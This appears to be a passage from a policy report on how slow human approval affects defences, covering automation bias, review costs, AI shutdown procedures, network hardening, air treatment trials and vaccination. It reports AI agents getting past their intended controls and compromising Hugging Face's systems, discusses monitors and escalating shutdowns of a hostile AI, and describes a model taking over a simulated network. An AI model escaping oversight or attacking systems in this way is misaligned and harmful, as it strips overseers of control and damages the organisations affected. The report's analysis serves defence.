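Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person sometimes notices a bad proposal and rejects it. Experiments on older kinds of automation suggest that people often do not. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), asked volunteers to monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Volunteers with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed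 its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

Time pressure may make people more likely to overtrust AI systems. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues staged a fire alarm while a robot offered to guide people out of a building. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

Neither experiment tested trained security staff or a modern AI system. A more accurate system would give people fewer chances to approve a mistake, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot, and a manager who has approved 500 good proposals may not read the next one closely.

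The longer a review takes, the more accurate the reviewer must be. In the earlier example, an imaginary company would lose $15,000 by isolating a server needlessly. Nearly all alarms about that server are false, so a reviewer who caught every false one would save about $14,900 per alarm. But a 30-minute review gives real intruders time to do damage averaging $12,600 per alarm, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 85 per cent of the false alarms.

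A one-minute review adds only about $660 in damage per alarm, so it is worthwhile if it catches just over 4 per cent of false alarms. But a hurried reviewer may also dismiss real attacks. If they dismissed one in ten, the average loss would rise by about another $1,900 per alarm, and they would have to catch about 17 per cent of false alarms to justify the review. A reviewer who approves everything catches no false alarms, so even a one-minute review would add to the loss with no benefit.

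A company can measure this by mixing a few deliberately bad proposals with the real ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Some airport X-ray machines do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to the picture of a passenger's bag.

The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI, because the AI's summary may be clear and persuasive even if it has misread the situation. If the AI proposes locking an employee's account because of a strange login, the reviewer could call the employee to ask about it. The call might take two minutes and would be a real check, which spending ten minutes on the summary might not be. Nobody can call about every alert, so it makes sense to require human approval only for the few actions that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

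### Who can order an AI shutdown

Someone also has to decide, during an incident, whether to shut down an AI system that has escaped its owners' control. OpenAI changed its procedure for this after its AI agents got past their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and the staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

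OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the 30 minutes would have taken up at most about 2 per cent of the warning time. But this claim is about a known incident, and detecting a new one is harder. For severe cases, the company wants to make the shutdown fully automatic, with people reviewing it afterwards.

A shutdown can be partial. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a tool that can halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. A duty engineer can reasonably stop one agent on weak evidence, because a mistake would do little harm.

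The decision becomes harder when the AI runs on many organisations' computers, because no single company can switch it off. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes different responses to accidents and to hostile systems. An accident might begin when many AI systems react to each other faster than people can follow. Automatic circuit breakers would disconnect the systems, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash, and people could reconnect them once they understood the problem.

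The plan against a hostile AI is a series of deliberate steps, each authorised by more senior people than the last. The first steps affect one system or one data centre, and the developers may be able to take them without outside help. The next might shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. The last would cut off electricity and industrial production, which could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher would reserve this last decision for the highest political leaders, acting on very strong evidence, but acknowledges that such evidence may not come quickly.

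The most powerful response is therefore likely to be the slowest to order. Automating it would remove that delay, but a false alarm could cause a catastrophe by itself, so Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable at this level. The paper raises the possibility of a rule for going ahead if nobody can reach the people in charge. Such a rule would need great care, because an ordinary communications failure might trigger it.

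Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing society to withstand a shutdown, for example by protecting supplies of food and medicine and adding backup power. These preparations would save lives in a shutdown, and leaders who expected less harm would be more willing to order one in time.

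## Defences that need no action during an attack

Some defences are already working when an attack begins, so they do not depend on how quickly a person, a preset rule or an AI system can respond. They are the best answer to worries about slow human approval, because they require no decision during the attack.

People still make decisions about these defences, but they make them before any attack. A company decides whether to divide up its network, and a school decides whether to pay for air filters. Such a decision can take two years without adding oversight latency. But without an attack to make the decision urgent, people may put it off indefinitely. They may also neglect a defence once they have it.

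### Stopping an intruder inside a network

Suppose an intruder takes over an office computer at three in the morning. A technician had logged in to it remotely to fix a fault, and because the session never closed properly, Windows still holds a reusable form of the technician's password, called a hash. If the technician's account also works on the company's servers, the intruder can copy the hash and use it to log in to them. Hutchins, writing on MalwareTech, describes several measures that would block the intruder without anyone being awake to respond.

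Protected credential storage secures the technician's hash. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps such secrets in a separate process that runs outside the operating system, so even an intruder with full control of Windows cannot copy them from its memory.

The intruder might then try the computer's own administrator account. Companies often set up all their machines with the same administrator password, so a password hash stolen from one may open every other machine that lets this account log in remotely. The intruder can move between them until they find one that holds a more powerful login. A Windows tool called LAPS (Local Administrator Password Solution) gives each machine a different password, so the stolen hash opens only the computer the intruder already controls. Credential Guard does not protect these local accounts, so a company needs both measures.

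An intruder without a useful password can still look for software flaws on other machines. Network segmentation divides a network into zones, and firewalls block any connection between them that the company has not allowed. Hutchins points out that most employees' computers rarely need to connect directly to each other, so a company can usually block those connections too. The WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, which it could not have exploited between machines that were unable to connect.

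Security software may also notice the intruder and quarantine the computer, but these barriers hold even if it does not.

Hutchins cites no measurement of how many intrusions such barriers stop. He does cite a test in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, had Anthropic's Mythos Preview model attack a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. But the institute had deliberately left the network vulnerable and undefended, so the test cannot show how much hardening would have helped. Newer models have also since replaced Mythos Preview. A company can run a more useful test on itself by giving friendly testers a workstation or a stolen password, as Hutchins suggests, and checking whether the barriers keep them from what a criminal would want.

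He gives no figures for how many companies have these protections either, but he calls shared administrator passwords a frequently overlooked risk. He says executives often avoid hardening their networks because they think it is slow, expensive and disruptive. Default settings can help. Since 2022, Microsoft has turned on Credential Guard by default in enterprise versions of Windows 11 on suitable machines, so many companies now have it without choosing to.

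### One-way data links

An intruder who gains control of a firewall can change its rules. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore considers software-only divisions weak protection for vital control systems and wants companies to use separate equipment.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It typically has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other, with no path back. A power station can use one to send turbine readings to its head office. Even an intruder who controlled every computer in the office could not send a command back through that link. Disconnecting the control systems during a crisis would also keep the intruder out, but someone would have to order it.

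The agency says that diodes can protect better than ordinary network gateways if experts design, configure and maintain them properly. But many programs begin with a handshake, in which the receiver confirms that it is ready. That confirmation cannot cross a diode, and the agency warns that a badly installed one can disrupt operations by dropping handshakes. Both sides need software that works without replies, and the sender may never learn that some data went missing. The diode also blocks patches and remote repairs, so staff have to install patches and make repairs another way.

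### Cleaning the air

A virus that spreads before people feel ill can travel far before anyone recognises an outbreak. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues favour treating indoor air because it can work during that time and against an unidentified virus (*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, 2025).

A HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filter catches at least 99.97 per cent of particles of the hardest size to trap, but it cleans only the air that its fan pulls through it. Engineers therefore measure such devices in equivalent air changes per hour. A device rated at six removes infectious particles as fast as six roomfuls of clean outdoor air an hour would. If a sick person stays in a room, the amount of virus in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to the total air changes per hour. Adding six air changes per hour to a room that already has two therefore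 cuts that level to a quarter.

Ultraviolet light disinfects the air without a filter. Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers often aim them across the top of a room with a high ceiling. Far-UVC lamps emit light at 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates living cells, so they can shine on people and disinfect the air they are breathing. *Exploring Far-UVC* describes a 2022 experiment in which far-UVC removed 98.4 per cent of airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour.

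Treating a room does not prevent infections elsewhere. If a share *f* of all infections happens through the air of treated rooms, and treatment divides those infections by *k*, total transmission falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

Buterin's estimate for disease includes a 4-fold reduction in infections from better air. If half of infections happened in treated rooms and treatment cut those to a quarter, the overall reduction from better air would be only 1.6-fold. His total reduction would then fall from 18-fold to about 7-fold, even if everyone quarantined when told. Even perfectly clean air in the treated rooms could only halve infections, because the other half would happen elsewhere.

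### Trials in care homes

Three recent trials tested air treatment in homes for older people. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) tested portable filters in bedrooms and shared rooms in England. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) tested conventional ultraviolet units in shared areas in Australia. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) tested far-UVC lamps in Denmark.

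In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer infections with the device. The range in brackets is the 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Trial | Design | Infections counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 91 homes, randomised | Respiratory | 0.92 (0.64–1.33) |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | 4 homes, with zones taking turns in random order | Respiratory | 0.91 (0.77–1.09) |
| Kristensen and colleagues, shared rooms | 1 home compared with 10, not randomised | Treated in hospital | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
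| Kristensen and colleagues, shared rooms and bedrooms | 1 home compared with the same 10 | Treated in hospital | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |

The English trial found no clear benefit, but its filters may have been too weak. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that two air-quality scientists, Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, each calculated that the filters changed the air only once or twice an hour. The CDC recommends five changes an hour. Their calculation seems reasonable, because each bedroom filter delivered 60 cubic metres of clean air an hour on its quietest setting. That is about 1.7 air changes an hour in a room of 36 cubic metres (15 square metres with a 2.4-metre ceiling).

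Allen and Marr also suspected that many filters were switched off. This is less convincing, because by the homes' own records the typical bedroom filter was in use on 97 per cent of days. No outsider visited to check, however, and some residents did interfere with the machines, including one who switched them off to save electricity.

The homes ran the filters on low settings largely because of noise. If a filter is too loud to run at full power every day, someone will have to decide to turn it up when an outbreak begins, just as someone has to decide to use a stockpile.

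The Danish results look much better, but they are hard to interpret. Each version of the treatment was in only one home, so anything else unusual about that home could explain the difference. The home with lamps in both bedrooms and shared rooms did worse than the one with lamps only in shared rooms, which Kristensen and colleagues regard as a sign of possible bias or chance. They also counted urinary infections, which people do not usually catch from the air. The company that made the lamps is among the affiliations listed on the paper. During checks, the researchers found a few lamps unplugged.

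In Australia, a later analysis of the trend over 110 weeks found 12.2 per cent fewer infections a week with the ultraviolet units on. The researchers added this analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes a comparison of 81 nursing homes before and after they installed ultraviolet light in their air conditioning. That comparison also found no statistically significant fall in COVID-19 cases.

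Better evidence may come from a French trial described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*. The trial uses 848 units in 12 nursing homes. Hidden filters block the ultraviolet light in some units, so staff cannot tell which ones are active. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for a randomised trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes.

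Studies in schools are somewhat more encouraging, though they mostly measure dust and smoke instead of disease. *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial* (Simona, Bartell and Vieira, 2025) found 39.9 per cent less fine-particle pollution in Los Angeles classrooms with HEPA filters. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* cites a 2025 trial in 95 Italian classrooms, where purifiers reduced pollution by 28 per cent and absences by 11 per cent. Children miss school for many reasons, so infections may have fallen by more or less than 11 per cent.

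Neither technology seems to be common yet. Only five of the 91 English homes had any air filters before the trial. Many buildings fitted better filters in their ventilation systems during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Lerner and colleagues cite a simulation in which upgrades of this kind cut measles risk in schools by only 28 to 33 per cent. Far-UVC has made less progress. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) attributes this partly to uncertain regulation and a lack of standard safety and performance guidelines. Some hospitals are still testing even the older kind of ultraviolet light. In October 2026 CHAIR (2026), a Canadian coalition against hospital infections, announced pilots of overhead units under letters of intent with health authorities in Manitoba and British Columbia.

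Cost is another obstacle, because the devices must run every day even if no attack ever comes. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a care home £10,275 over five years, about two-thirds of it for electricity and replacement filters. Far-UVC costs much more, at $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 1,000 square feet, according to Lerner and colleagues.

The long-term safety of far-UVC is also uncertain. Lerner and colleagues found only one long-term study in people, which followed six eye doctors for a year, with an average exposure of 6.7 hours a week. The lamps produce ozone too, so a building needs good ventilation or carbon filters to use them safely.

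### Vaccination and stored masks

Vaccination before an outbreak trains the immune system to recognise a pathogen, so the body responds when it arrives even if no doctor has noticed an outbreak. For a disease with a good vaccine, this may protect people far better than clean air can. Lerner and colleagues describe a model of measles in schools that combined HEPA filters, much more ventilation and powerful portable air cleaners. In the model, unvaccinated pupils in those schools still faced 30 times the risk of vaccinated pupils with ordinary air.

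To stop a disease from spreading, the share of people who are immune must exceed 1 − 1/R0. For measles with an R0 of 15, that is about 93 per cent. If a vaccine protects 97 per cent of those who receive it, at least 96 per cent of people need to be vaccinated, so a small number of refusals can let the disease spread.

Vaccine coverage can be very high where health services make an effort. In the English trial, 94 per cent of residents had received an influenza vaccine and 96 per cent a COVID-19 vaccine. Residents still averaged about one respiratory infection per winter, probably partly because many other viruses cause coughs and colds.

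An attacker could also design a virus to evade existing vaccines. Vaccinating everyone against a threat that never arrives may do harm. If a vaccine caused nerve damage as often as the 1976 swine flu vaccine did, giving it to 300 million people would injure about 3,000 of them.

Masks work against a wide range of airborne diseases, but only when people wear them. Someone must first recognise the outbreak, officials must advise people to wear masks, and people must follow the advice. Handing masks out beforehand saves delivery time, as keeping antibiotics at home does, but the other delays remain. People could avoid those delays by wearing masks every day, but Lerner and colleagues expect that many would refuse and that the policy could harm education, mental health and the economy.

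### Keeping the defences working

The table compares the work each defence needs before and during an attack.

| Defence | Work in peacetime | Action during an attack | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected credential storage | Suitable hardware; exceptions for older programs | None | A password that its owner reveals |
| Different administrator passwords | Setting up each machine; guarding the stored passwords | None | An account that works on many machines |
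| Network segmentation | New rules when equipment or suppliers change | None | Misuse of a permitted connection |
| One-way data link | Expert design and maintenance | None | Infected portable drives |
| Air filter | Electricity; a new filter about once a year | None, if it already runs fast enough | Infection at close range or in untreated places |
| Far-UVC lamp | Electricity; new lamps; ozone control | None, if it is already on | Infection in untreated places |
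| Vaccination | Doses for new people; boosters for some diseases | None | A pathogen that the vaccine does not match |
| Stored masks | Replacing old stock | Recognising the outbreak, issuing advice, wearing the masks | Spread before the advice |

Apart from the masks, all of these defences work without anyone's approval during an attack, but they can fail unnoticed. A firewall rule added for a one-week project may stay in place for years, and a clogged air filter looks much the same from outside as a clean one. Companies and building owners therefore need regular inspections, which are easy to postpone when nothing seems wrong.

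People can also switch off a defence during an attack. A supplier might ask a company to open a blocked connection so the supplier can repair a failing server, when neither knows that an intruder caused the fault. A slow approval would help the defender here, because the connection stays blocked until a manager decides. A data diode is harder to bypass quickly, since someone would have to install another link.

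### Buterin's optimistic view

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defences like these could become much stronger and more widespread. He objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He reasons that if the strongest AI could turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

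Buterin is similarly hopeful about software. An AI that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for developers, who could then remove them before release. Developers could also prove mathematically that important code does what they intend. He expects some flaws to remain where programmers have not worked out exactly what they want, or in programs that do not matter much for security. Users of critical systems would no longer have to install patches before attackers found the flaws.

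The evidence for this is thin. Buterin supports it with a falling trend in bug rates that he got from an AI research tool. Experience since then suggests the transition could be long, because maintainers have patched only a small share of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models have found. Those flaws were in software that people already use, though, so the backlog does not rule out making new programs safe.

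Buterin calls his arguments speculative and accepts that many of his measures are unrealistic in the short term. He also says that, for defence to succeed, the leading AI must not control the authorities responsible for physical security, be able to disable every country's defences by hacking them, or persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary. An air filter that is not connected to the internet meets the hacking condition more easily than his network of sensors does.

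His biological defences also leave out some threats he mentions, namely mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life (organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones, which human immune systems might not recognise). He thinks people could find defences against both, but neither clean air nor today's vaccines would stop a drone. The designers of a fixed barrier have to guess what it will face, and an attacker may have years to look for a way around it.

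A barrier that partly works can still give people more time to respond. Suppose each person infected with a new virus infects three others after five days. New infections then grow from 100 to 100,000 per five-day period in about 31 days. If cleaner air cuts transmission by a third, the same growth takes about 50 days. The extra 18 days are more than the 15 that a faster pandemic declaration could have saved vaccine makers in 2009. But if cleaner air cut transmission by 9 per cent, about the size of the uncertain effects in the English and Australian trials, it would add only three days.
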